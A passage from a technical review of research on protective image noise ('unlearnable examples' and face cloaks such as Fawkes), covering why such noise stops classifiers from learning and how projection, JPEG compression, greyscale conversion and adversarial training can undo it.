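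The result refutes the linear version of the account but not the broader idea of a shortcut, since a small network can still sort the noise easily. Liu and colleagues tested the broader idea by adding each photo's noise to a different, randomly chosen photo. A network trained on autoregressive noise predicted the label associated with the noise 99.5% of the time, whatever the photo showed. The figure was 94.1% for the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues, but below 18% for a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. That noise works only together with its own photo, so not every method works by letting the network identify the label from the noise alone.

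### Useful features behind a low score

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 photos had learned useful features that their last layer weighted badly. They saved the network after every pass through the photos, froze everything except the last layer, trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean photos and measured its accuracy on clean test pictures. Even a network with random weights scored 36.0% in this test, so only higher scores indicate that training had helped.

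What the network learned depended on the type of noise. With class-targeted error-maximising noise, it scored 8.0% as trained but 70.0% with a new last layer. This fits Fowl and colleagues' explanation that such noise carries real features of the wrong category. With autoregressive noise, the network scored 58.7% with a new last layer. With error-minimising noise, it scored only 39.6% with a new last layer when each photo had its own pattern, and 34.1% when each category shared one, which is lower than the score with random weights.

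The claim that perturbed photos teach a network nothing is therefore nearly true for error-minimising noise on this network, but quite wrong for error-maximising noise. The effect also depends on the network's design. A vision transformer trained on photos with any of the eleven kinds of noise did at least seven points better than one with random weights, while GoogLeNet, an older design built from small filters, often did worse after training than it did with random weights.

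These scores come from the point in training when each network did best. The method still isn't a practical way round the noise. In the team's 2022 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained only on 5,000 clean photos reached 81%, so a trainer with that many clean photos would do better to ignore the protected ones. The finding matters more for privacy, because a network that seems to have failed can still contain information about the photos.

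### Removing the noise with a linear model

If a linear model can find the noise, it can also help to remove it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call their method orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear model on the protected photos. For CIFAR-10 it has ten lists of 3,072 weights, one for each category. If the noise is the best predictor, the lists will resemble the noise.
2. Convert the lists into ten directions of length one, all at right angles to one another. Call the matrix of these directions Q.
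3. Remove from every photo x whatever lies along these directions: x_new = x − QQᵀx.
4. Train an ordinary network on the new photos.

An example with two pixels and one direction illustrates the third step. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the photo is (5, 10), the photo's extent along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 times the direction from the photo leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along that direction.

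The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures after training on the protected photos, then with the new last layer, and finally after training on projected photos.

| Noise | As trained | New last layer | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per category | 14.5% | 34.1% | 90.0% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.6% | 39.6% | 65.2% |
| Random, per category | 10.0% | 66.8% | 90.4% |
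| Synthetic squares | 25.8% | 43.3% | 88.0% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 8.0% | 70.0% | 14.7% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 58.7% | 13.0% |

Shared error-minimising noise ruins the network but is easy to remove from the photos. With class-targeted error-maximising noise, the network still learns useful features, but projection barely helps against the noise. A trainer would have to know which kind of noise the photos contain or try several remedies.

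A trainer can't always find noise that is linearly separable, which is why projection failed against error-maximising noise. A linear model fits that noise perfectly on its own, but the trainer has only the sum of photo and noise. On those sums, a linear model reached 62.4%, not far above its score on clean photos. Its weights resembled the content of the photos, so projection removed the wrong directions.

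Subtracting the average picture of each category is simpler but also fails, leaving accuracy at 13% for the synthetic squares. The trainer can't tell which average to subtract from a test picture without knowing its category, and subtracting a different average from each category probably adds a new shared pattern to the training photos.

Projection lowers accuracy even on clean photos, from 94.4% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 26.8% on CIFAR-100. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues offer the number of directions removed, which is 100 for CIFAR-100, as an explanation. That can't be the whole explanation, because projection also removed 100 directions from CIFAR-100 photos with shared random noise, and accuracy was still 51.2%. In clean photos, the linear model presumably finds directions that carry real content, which projection then removes.

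### Real features first, noise later

A network's low final test accuracy also doesn't reflect what it learned earlier in training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, followed a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10 photos. For about three epochs, its accuracy rose on both the training photos and clean test pictures. Training accuracy then rose sharply while test accuracy fell steeply. They found the same pattern in other networks and on CIFAR-100. The network had evidently begun to learn what the pictures showed before it began relying on the noise.

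Measurements by Liu and colleagues support this. They compared the direction in which a batch of protected photos would change the network's weights with the direction for the same photos without noise. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Before training, the similarity was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight methods tested, so the protected photos changed the network in roughly the same direction as clean ones would have. By the tenth epoch it was close to zero for all of them. The timing varied by method. With error-minimising noise the similarity was already slightly negative after one epoch, while with autoregressive noise it was still 0.97 after four.

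The faster a network learns the noise, the less it learns from the photos in the meantime. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* found that noise that is learned faster keeps peak test accuracy lower. One kind that is learned more slowly was seven times less effective if the trainer stopped at the eighth epoch.

Dang and colleagues traced the takeover to the first layers of the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean photos, then copied its first two blocks into one new network and its last two into another. They froze the copied blocks and trained the rest of each network on protected photos. The network with clean early layers did better on clean test pictures. They infer that early layers pick up the noise and pass on misleading signals that even well-trained later layers cannot correct. Their countermeasure, progressive staged training, slows learning in the early layers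 first.

The comparison is slightly biased against the later layers, because frozen late layers receive signals from newly trained early layers that they were never fitted to, which could lower accuracy even without noise. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, reduced this problem by training both versions of a network side by side, so that each block could adapt to its neighbours. They used visible shortcuts, such as a digit in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture that indicated its category. No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while late layers mostly lost the real features. If faint noise behaves in the same way, protecting the early layers would solve only part of the problem.

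Some networks keep the useful features they learn from perturbed photos. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer at each stage of training, the features were most useful in the first epochs for autoregressive and shared random noise. For error-maximising noise, they kept improving throughout training, even though test accuracy stayed low. A trainer facing either of the first two kinds of noise should therefore save an early version of the network, while one facing error-maximising noise should keep a late version and replace its last layer.

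### Noise made with a linear classifier

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues used linear separability as a recipe. Their method, perturbation-induced linearisation, replaces the deep surrogate with a linear classifier f, which they first train on the clean photos. They then hold its weights fixed and look for the noise δ that minimises

λ · L(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · D(f(x − δ), u), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 8/255

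Here L is the usual loss, y is the photo's label, and u gives every category the same probability. D measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from u, and λ is 0.9. The user posts x − δ. The first term makes the classifier predict the label from the noise alone. The second makes it assign similar probabilities to every category for the posted photo, which hides the part of the content that a linear model can use. A network trained on these photos learns to associate −δ with the label.

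Making the noise for all of CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on the protected photos was 12.8% accurate, compared with 23.9% for the synthetic squares in the same tests. A ResNet-50 was 20.3% accurate. On CIFAR-100 and 100 categories of ImageNet, the ResNet-18 reached only about 2%. Making noise that works against deep networks evidently does not require a deep surrogate.

Liu and colleagues propose that all such noise works by making a deep network behave more like a linear model, which is too simple to recognise objects well. They couldn't measure this directly, so they tested how far accuracy fell on adversarial examples made in a single step, an attack that works well on nearly linear models. With steps of 1/255, a network trained on half protected and half clean photos lost 44 percentage points, while one trained only on clean photos lost 28. All eight noise methods increased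 the loss.

The test only weakly supports the proposal, because a network can be easy to attack without being close to linear. Autoregressive noise, which a linear model classifies least accurately, added 25 points to the drop, while the linearly separable squares added 14. If the drop measured linearity caused by linear shortcuts, the squares should have added more.

Linear models also resist the noise better than deep ones. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on protected CIFAR-10 photos. These classifiers labelled over 30% of clean test pictures correctly, while deep networks could fall to about 10%, which is chance level. A deep network that had merely become linear should still score around 30%, so something else must lower its accuracy. Most likely, it relies on the noise and neglects the content.

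Zhu and colleagues suggest that effective noise reduces the mutual information between a network's features for clean and protected photos, which is how much can be learned about one set of features from the other. Across ten kinds of noise, including ordinary random noise, larger reductions mostly went with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). Both were larger in deeper networks. A linear model works on the pixels themselves, which the noise barely changes, whereas the layers of a deep network can amplify a small change. But the reduction may be a symptom rather than a cause, because any network that relies on the noise will produce different features when the noise is missing, whatever made it rely on the noise.

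How well a trainer can remove the noise depends on which explanation is right. If the linear part of the noise does the damage, orthogonal projection should work well against the noise of Liu and colleagues, and the trainer need not restore the photos exactly. If deep layers amplify small changes, even a faint remainder of the noise could keep accuracy low. Liu and colleagues do not expect their noise to be impossible to overcome, because the protected photos still show the same content. They count the noise as successful if the trainer needs far more computing time to learn from the photos.

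## Whether the noise survives resizing and compression

Social platforms usually shrink uploaded photos and save them again in a compressed format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* that this makes pages load faster, saves bandwidth and fits photos to different screens. A scraper generally gets the version that the platform displays, but the user computed the noise for the original pixels. Routine processing can therefore weaken the noise even if nobody is trying to remove it. A trainer can also compress the photos on purpose with almost no effort.

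### What an upload does to the pixels

Shrinking a photo combines several pixels into one. The simplest method halves the width and height by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels. If the noise changes the four pixels of a block by +8, −8, −8 and +8 levels, the average change is 0 and the noise disappears. If it changes all four by +8, the average change is still +8. Shrinking therefore removes fine (high-frequency) patterns that change sign from pixel to pixel and keeps coarse (low-frequency) ones.

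JPEG, the most common format for photos, also loses fine detail first, but in a different way:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. Most software then halves the resolution of the colour values, because people see fine colour detail poorly.
2. Cut the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. Write each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient.
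4. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round to the nearest whole number. To display the photo, software multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes again.

Rounding causes most of the damage to the noise. Suppose a coefficient is 3 in the clean photo and 15 with the noise. With a step of 40, both round to 0, so the noise is gone from that coefficient. With a step of 5, the 3 becomes 5 and the 15 stays at 15, so most of the noise remains. Both steps are realistic, since one medium-frequency pattern in the standard table for brightness has a step of 40 at quality 30 and 5 at quality 90, on a scale up to 100.

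Rounding can also enlarge a difference. With a step of 40, coefficients of 18 and 22 become 0 and 40. Compression therefore doesn't reliably remove the noise, and its effect depends on how the noise is arranged. If noise changes every pixel of a block by 8 levels up or down at random, each of the 64 coefficients moves by about 8, and rounding with a step of 40 removes most of that. If the same changes follow a single wave pattern, one coefficient can move by 64, which is too large for a step of 40 to round away.

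Researchers first studied compression as a remedy for adversarial examples aimed at classifiers that were already trained. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested a classifier that gave its top label for ordinary ImageNet photos a probability of about 0.6. Noise of 1/255 cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and saving the noisy photos as JPEG at quality 75 raised it to just over 0.4. With noise of 5/255 or 10/255, compression hardly helped. They also took the changes that JPEG had made to each photo, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the noisy photo. This did not help at all, so JPEG had not worked simply by disturbing the picture.

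### Tests on face cloaks

The developers of Fawkes expected platforms to compress photos, so they tested their cloaks against several kinds of processing. They used photos from FaceScrub and cloaks made with an adversarially trained extractor. Random rotations, shifts and zooms left the protection rate at 100%. Blurring the photos left it above 98%, but cut the recogniser's accuracy on other people by up to 18%. Random noise also reduced that accuracy without reducing protection. They tested compression with a variant of JPEG that Facebook and Twitter reportedly used, at qualities from 95 down to 5. Stronger compression lowered the protection rate, but it lowered the accuracy on other people more.

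They concluded that image compression could not defeat their cloaks, because a trainer would lose more than it gained. That argument is reasonable when the trainer chooses whether to compress a collection. It doesn't apply when the platform compresses the photos, because the trainer has only the compressed copies and gives nothing up. In that case, the user needs to know how far compression lowers the protection rate. A trainer could also keep the gallery as it is and search a compressed copy only when the first search finds no good match, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with two extractors.

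The tests also assumed that the trainer knows exactly which extractor produced the cloaks. Fawkes's developers call this the strongest possible assumption about the trainer, but a trainer who uses that extractor is the easiest to mislead. A cloak that barely works on another extractor is more likely to fail when compression weakens it.

Wang and colleagues, who propose replacing faces with synthetic ones, judged cloaks much less favourably. They saved cloaked photos as JPEG at quality 90, a mild setting, and separately added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1). They then used two recognisers to measure how similar the cloaked faces were to the originals. Both treatments clearly weakened Fawkes and OPOM, the one-mask method of Zhong and Deng. Compression did not weaken AMT-GAN, which adds make-up to the face instead of pixel noise,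 and random noise weakened it only slightly.

This test probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers selected 100 photos on which the protection had changed the face's identity a lot. Almost any change to photos chosen this way is likely to make the protection less effective. Compression may also be a smaller problem for these tools than the choice of recogniser. In the same study, Amazon's service and Face++ still scored most of the protected photos above the similarity threshold for a match.

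Yahn and colleagues tested their FaceCloak masks with added noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They computed the masks on one recogniser and tested them on others. They report that the masks remained effective, though the results varied with the recogniser and the treatment. They give these results only as curves. FaceCloak has an advantage here because it allows more noise around the eyes, nose and mouth, so compression has more noise to remove. As in FaceCloak's other tests, the cloaked photo was the query, so the result may not hold for compressed photos in a gallery.

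### Image Shortcut Squeezing

Unlearnable examples did much worse than Fawkes in tests of compression. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tried three simple treatments on 12 kinds of noise. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who made noise with a linear classifier.)

- Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one brightness value. Brightness counts green about twice as much as red, so noise of +8 in red and −4 in green cancels almost completely.
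- Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer levels. With only the levels 0, 85, 170 and 255, a value of 100 and a noisy value of 108 both become 85.
- JPEG compression was very strong, at quality 10.

They treated the protected CIFAR-10 photos, trained a new ResNet-18 on them and tested it on clean pictures. They report an average accuracy of 81.73%, which is 38 percentage points higher than the best earlier method of processing the photos achieved. Without treatment, accuracy in their figures averages about 32% across the 12 kinds of noise, two of which did little harm. The table shows clean test accuracy for five of the 12 kinds and for unprotected photos.

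| Noise | Surrogate | Untreated | Greyscale | Fewer levels | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% | 92.4% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| Error-minimising | Slightly trained | 21.1% | 93.0% | 36.5% | 81.5% |
| Error-minimising, built to resist adversarial training | Slightly trained | 25.4% | 92.8% | 40.8% | 82.3% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | Fully trained | 8.2% | 9.1% | 46.0% | 83.9% |
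| Synthetic squares | None | 19.1% | 82.5% | 66.2% | 83.0% |
| Autoregressive | None | 13.3% | 34.0% | 31.5% | 85.2% |

Greyscale conversion completely removes the effect of error-minimising noise but does nothing against error-maximising noise. JPEG compression works against every kind but lowers accuracy on clean photos by about nine points. A trainer who compresses every photo therefore doesn't need to know which kind of noise the photos carry.

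Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the surrogate. Networks tend to learn coarse patterns early in training and fine ones later. Huang and colleagues' loop uses a surrogate that has had little training, so the noise is coarse and differs strongly between the colours. Fowl and colleagues used a fully trained network, which produces fine noise. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues computed noise on a surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 epochs. The noise became finer at each stage, whether it lowered the loss or raised it. One of the 12 methods also supports the explanation. It minimises the loss on a fully trained network, and JPEG compression raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on photos protected this way from 71.5% to 85.5%, while greyscale conversion reduced it to 61.9%.

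Another test showed that the treatments act on the noise itself. A network trained on error-minimising noise correctly labelled 99.9% of new pictures that carried the same noise. After those pictures were treated, it labelled only 11.9% correctly, because the compressed pictures no longer contained the signal it had learned to use.

The treatments were less successful on larger photos and against stronger noise. In a test with 100 ImageNet categories, a network trained on clean photos reached 62.0% accuracy. The synthetic squares cut this to 26.3%, and the best treatment raised it only to 31.4%. Error-minimising noise cut accuracy to 31.5%, and JPEG compression raised it to 49.9%. On CIFAR-10, with the stronger noise budget of 16/255, the best single treatment for error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 63.4%.

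A user who expects compression can include it when computing the noise. Liu and colleagues added a greyscale step to the error-minimising method, and the new noise withstood greyscale conversion, with a network trained on the converted photos reaching only 16.6% accuracy. JPEG compression still raised accuracy to 76.7%. Adding a JPEG step failed, as accuracy after compression was still 83.1%. When they enlarged the synthetic squares and made them grey to withstand both treatments, the noise stopped working even without treatment, and a network trained on the photos reached 93%. They still expect somebody to design noise that withstands their treatments.

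### Why the two sets of tests disagree

Liu and colleagues didn't test Fawkes or LowKey because they considered these tools similar to some of the 12 methods. Their results therefore don't directly contradict those of Fawkes's developers, and several differences between the studies could explain why the results differ.

Picture size is probably the most important factor. A JPEG block of 8 by 8 pixels covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 1/28 of the width of the 224-pixel face photos in the Fawkes tests. In a face photo, a change that spans an eye extends over several blocks and is nearly uniform within each one. It therefore mainly shifts each block's average value, which JPEG stores relatively precisely. A CIFAR-10 picture has little room for patterns that span several blocks.

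One of Liu and colleagues' own results supports this. Fawkes's most effective cloaks are made with an adversarially trained feature extractor, and one of the 12 methods, a robust version of error-minimising noise, also uses an adversarially trained surrogate model. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression raised the accuracy of models trained on images with this noise from 25.4% to 82.3%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy only from 11.1% to 18.2%, so the noise survived JPEG almost fully, while greyscale conversion raised accuracy to 44.7%.

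Compression also affects the tasks differently. Once it makes the noise less predictive of the labels than the image content, a classifier in training can rely on the content, and accuracy can recover quickly. Matching a gallery photo doesn't involve this choice between noise and content. Compression only moves the photo's vector part of the way back towards the user's real face, which may not be far enough for a match.

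Finally, the two groups judged success differently, and both can be right about their own trainer. Fawkes's developers compared the loss of protection with the loss of accuracy on everyone else, and found the loss of accuracy larger. For Liu and colleagues' trainer, strong compression lowers accuracy by about nine points on clean photos and raises it by about 50 on protected ones.

### Noise spread over all frequencies

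Two papers from 2026 present noise designed to survive such treatments. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) begin with the effect of a low-pass filter, which removes the fine patterns in a picture and keeps the coarse ones. They removed roughly the upper half of the frequencies from protected CIFAR-10 photos and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Filtering raised the model's accuracy from 13.5% to 54.2% with the synthetic squares and from 16.4% to 23.6% with error-minimising noise.

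The certified noise from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* lost much of its effect on CIFAR-100, where the filter raised accuracy from 2.6% to 56.2%. This shows how easily a trainer can end up with a network that the certificate doesn't cover, though it doesn't disprove the certificate.

FUSE trains a small network to produce the noise for each photo, within a budget of 8/255. During training, a random filter T removes one band of frequencies from the protected photo:

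T(x + δ) = F⁻¹(M · F(x + δ))

Here F converts the picture into frequencies, M sets a random band of them to zero, and F⁻¹ converts the rest back into a picture. The noise has to keep the surrogate's loss low whichever band is missing, so it can't depend on any single band. A second term rewards noise whose energy is spread more evenly over the frequencies. Two more terms link the coarse and fine parts of the picture, one of them by pushing the surrogate to make the same prediction from each part.

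On CIFAR-10, FUSE reduced accuracy to 9.4% without the filter and 10.1% with it. When Cai and colleagues trained a version without the random filter, accuracy after filtering was 57.4%, so the random filter accounts for most of the gain. Much fainter noise, with a budget of 2/255, still reduced accuracy to 11.0% without filtering and 15.5% with it, so a small remainder of noise can evidently be enough if it has the right form.

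They then combined the filter with JPEG compression at different qualities. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 82.2% |
| Error-minimising | 25.5% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 76.4% | 81.9% |
| Synthetic squares | 57.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| Certified | 23.8% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 43.8% | 54.8% |
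| FUSE | 11.0% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 31.6% | 54.6% |

Cai and colleagues describe accuracy under FUSE as close to random guessing over a wide range of qualities. That is fair at quality 80 or 90, but at quality 10 the network reached two-thirds of the accuracy it would have had on clean photos, and the older certified noise did just as well as FUSE. FUSE held up much better on 100 categories of ImageNet, where accuracy stayed below 10% at every quality from 10 to 90, compared with 55% to 62% for clean photos. This again suggests that compression weakens noise on larger pictures less than tests on tiny ones imply.

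In the table, error-minimising noise was still quite effective at quality 90 but had lost most of its effect at quality 70. Users' photos may therefore stay protected on a platform that compresses lightly but not on one that compresses more heavily.

Cai and colleagues argue that earlier noise is weak because it depends on high frequencies, but their own results only partly support this. Error-minimising noise lost little of its effect when they deleted the fine patterns, and it kept accuracy near 10% when they deleted the coarse half instead, so it can work in either range. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its weakness was its dependence on colour, which a frequency filter does not remove. Cai and colleagues do not report testing FUSE with greyscale conversion, so it may have the same weakness.

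### Noise in brightness and colour

DUNE, the method in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines two kinds of noise. One is ordinary pixel noise of up to 8/255, which pushes each photo towards a wrong category, as Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted noise did. The other adds one constant to all of a photo's red values, another to the green and a third to the blue. All photos in a category get the same three constants.

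A constant shift is the coarsest possible pattern, so it survives both averaging and compression well. Raising a whole JPEG block by 10 levels raises the coefficient of the uniform pattern by 80. The standard step for this coefficient in the brightness layer is 80 at quality 10, so even at that setting the shift moves the stored value by a whole step.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photos with DUNE's noise was 13.3% accurate. Accuracy was 10.2% after the photos were converted to greyscale and 28.9% after JPEG compression. With the same compression, accuracy was between 79% and 82% for 11 of 12 earlier kinds of noise, and 43% for the twelfth. On 100 categories of ImageNet, accuracy with DUNE's noise was 7.9% after JPEG compression and 14.7% after greyscale conversion.

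The developers tested the two parts of the noise separately, and the results fit Liu and colleagues' explanation. With the pixel noise alone, JPEG restored accuracy to about 81%, while greyscale conversion left it below 10%. With the colour shift alone, JPEG restored accuracy to only 32%, but greyscale conversion restored it to 64%, so each part holds up better against the treatment that weakens the other. DUNE adds the colour shift on top of the 8/255 budget and limits it by visible difference instead of a fixed number of levels, so some of DUNE's lead may come from a larger total change.

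A trainer who knows about DUNE can remove the colour shift with simple arithmetic. If the average red value of a photo is 100 and the noise adds 6 to every pixel, the average becomes 106. Subtracting each photo's own average from its red values gives the same result with or without the noise. When DUNE's developers normalised each colour of each photo in this way and then applied JPEG compression, the classifier's accuracy rose to 68.0%, compared with about 80% for earlier kinds of noise. They present this as evidence of robustness. DUNE did better than the earlier noise, but two operations that need little computation still gave the trainer a usable classifier. A trainer can also use networks that try to reconstruct the clean photo, but these are more demanding.

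### Resizing

Resizing should be tested separately, because real photos often shrink far more than in the 2 by 2 example. Suppose a face is 1,120 pixels wide in a phone photo and a recogniser reduces it to 112 pixels. Each new pixel is then the average of 100 original ones. If the noise is +8 or −8 at random in each original pixel, averaging reduces it to about 8/√100, or 0.8 levels. Noise that stays constant over areas of 10 by 10 pixels keeps its full strength, but these blotches are easier to see on a smooth cheek.

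The post-processing tests described so far mostly didn't resize the pictures. Fawkes's developers came no closer than a random zoom of up to 15%, which didn't reduce protection. Yahn and colleagues list no resizing among their treatments. Cai and colleagues' filter comes closer, since it removes roughly the detail that a picture loses when its width and height are halved. FUSE passed that test easily, but the filtered pictures kept their original number of pixels, so the network still received the remaining noise at its original scale.

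The synthetic squares show why the filter is an imperfect substitute. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels would shrink the 8 by 8 pixel squares but leave them otherwise intact, yet the filter raised accuracy from 13.5% to 54.2%. Perhaps the network had relied on the sharp edges between the squares, which the filter smooths.

Size also matters for face cloaks, since LowKey worked less well on full-size photos. Parlayıcı and colleagues avoided most of the loss from rescaling by accounting for rescaling when they computed the noise. The same method should work for a platform's resizing if the user knows the final size. A user could also shrink the photo to that size before adding the noise, so that the platform is less likely to resize it.

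Older research on adversarial examples gives mixed evidence. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which resizing, rotating or shifting a picture undid the noise. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial pictures and photographed them with a phone. A large share still misled the classifier, even though this process changes a picture's size, sharpness and colours. However, that noise only had to fool a classifier that had already been trained, and some of it was stronger than most protective noise.

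### Simulated and real uploads

All the compression tests above simulate an upload in software. Wang and colleagues tested Fawkes and OPOM using JPEG at quality 90 and random noise to imitate social platforms' processing. Fawkes's developers chose a JPEG variant that two platforms reportedly used. Neither test uploaded cloaked photos to a platform and downloaded them again.

An upload may change a photo in several ways. The platform can shrink it, compress it at an undisclosed quality and store it in several sizes, and a friend who saves and reposts it puts it through more processing. A cloak could survive each step on its own but fail after all of them. The platform can also change its settings at any time, so a cloak that survives an upload this year may not survive one next year.

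A simple, direct test would be to upload cloaked and clean copies of the same photos, download both and run the same recogniser on them. It would need enough people and photos to separate the platform's effect from differences between faces. Users can see how much a platform changed a photo by downloading it and comparing its dimensions and file size with the original, but this doesn't show whether the cloak still works on the trainer's recogniser.

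## Whether the noise survives cleaning and changed training

A platform compresses every photo the same way, but a trainer who suspects that a collection is protected can change how the network learns, or use a second network to redraw the photos without the noise before training starts. These methods take computing time, and some also need unprotected photos.

Stronger versions of the usual random changes to training photos are not enough to restore normal accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, and the best brought a classifier to 58.51% accuracy, compared with about 95% on clean photos. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023) got similar results in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*. Blanking out a random square of each picture gave 23.8%, and a method that picks combinations of changes automatically gave 56.3%. None of the four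 methods they compared exceeded 26% against the synthetic squares.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most harmful ones. The trainer solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over η of L(f(x′ + η), y) ], subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

where x′ is the scraped photo, including any protective noise, and η is a further change that raises the loss as much as possible. The trainer recomputes η for every batch, usually in about ten gradient steps on the pixels, and then updates the weights once.

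Suppose the protective noise has raised a pixel by 8 levels and the network has begun to use this as a sign of "cat". With ε at 8/255, the adversarial change can lower the pixel by 8 levels and remove the sign. It can do this at every pixel, so the loss stays high if the network relies on the noise. To lower the loss, the network has to use features that survive changes of this size, such as the outline of an ear.

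Huang and colleagues reached about 79% on CIFAR-10 in this way. Later groups did somewhat better. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, report 84.4% with error-minimising noise and 83.9% with error-maximising noise. (This is a different team from the Yu and colleagues who built the synthetic squares.)

Most of the remaining gap arises because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, even on clean photos. On clean CIFAR-10 photos, the same procedure reached 85.2%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. The loss is greater on larger pictures. Dang and colleagues, who developed progressive staged training, tested a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean photos from 80.7% to 65.7%, and reached only 50% to 52% on protected ones.

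Adversarial training is also slow, because each update of the weights needs about ten extra gradient calculations. Yu, Wang and colleagues took 229 minutes on a single graphics card to train a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, compared with 16 minutes for normal training.

The one-pixel shortcut is a kind of noise that defeats adversarial training. It sets a single pixel to an extreme value, at the same place in every photo of a category. Adversarial training left accuracy at 9.5%, because it changed each pixel by at most 8 levels, too little to hide one that the noise had moved by 100 or 200. However, a person can see such a pixel, so the noise is less invisible than users want.

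In the comparable test for face cloaks, Fawkes's protection rate fell to 64% when the trainer's extractor had much more adversarial training than the user's. Faint changes to a photo hardly move the face's vector in such an extractor, so a cloak that stays within the visual limit can leave the photo too close to the user's real face. The system still failed to recognise about two in three clean photos, which is far better for the user than the 84% accuracy that classifiers regain. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues removed the protection more thoroughly by fine-tuning an extractor on samples from the cloaking tools.

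### Robust unlearnable examples

Fu and colleagues designed a response to adversarial training in 2022. Their robust unlearnable examples add a third level to the error-minimising problem:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of max over η of L(f(x + δ + η), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_u and ‖η‖ ≤ ε_a

The user looks for noise δ that keeps the loss low even after the trainer adds the change η that raises it most. In practice, the user adversarially trains the surrogate while computing the noise.

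The noise works if the trainer uses the adversarial budget that the user expected. Dang and colleagues followed Fu's setting, with a budget of 8/255 for the noise and 4/255 for adversarial training. A ResNet-18 reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% when the photos carried ordinary error-minimising noise. The average accuracy over six networks was 43.6%.

When Yu, Wang and colleagues doubled the trainer's budget to 8/255, accuracy rose to 86.0%. That is slightly more than adversarial training achieved on clean photos, so the noise had stopped working. The larger budget works because a trainer who can lower a pixel by 8 levels can cancel noise that raised it by 8, whereas a limit of 4 leaves at least 4 levels of noise. The user can't make the noise much stronger without people seeing it, but the trainer can increase the adversarial budget and lose a few points of accuracy.

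Robust noise still makes some other methods less effective, although compression on CIFAR-10 and most forms of cleaning can overcome it.

### Choosing the most harmful augmentation

Like adversarial training, adversarial augmentation searches for the changes that raise the network's loss most, but it uses ordinary picture changes instead of pixel noise. UEraser, the best-known version, makes several altered copies of each photo with three kinds of change, one of which swaps the colour channels. It trains the network only on the copy with the highest loss. After some epochs it makes only one copy of each photo to save time. These changes aren't limited to a fixed noise size, so they can destroy patterns that adversarial training would leave intact.

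Different groups report very different results for UEraser with the same noise, dataset and network. For error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 90.8% accuracy according to Jiang and colleagues, 86.1% according to Dang and colleagues and 67.1% according to Yu, Wang and colleagues. The last group found that one reason is that they report accuracy at the end of training, and the network went back to relying on the noise once UEraser reduced the number of copies. Its best epoch reached 76.0%. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy was 3.8% at the end and 46.3% at the best epoch, so a trainer would need some clean pictures to know when to stop.

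Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to automate the choice of changes. (Their Dang is not the one behind staged training.) Their method has three stages:

1. Train a surrogate on the protected photos until its loss is close to zero. It now depends on the noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and search up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, for combinations that raise its loss most. Two penalties limit how far the result may differ from the photo, in its pixels and in the features another network extracts from it.
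3. Train a new classifier on photos altered by these combinations. For the first 50 epochs, use the altered copy with the highest loss, as in UEraser.

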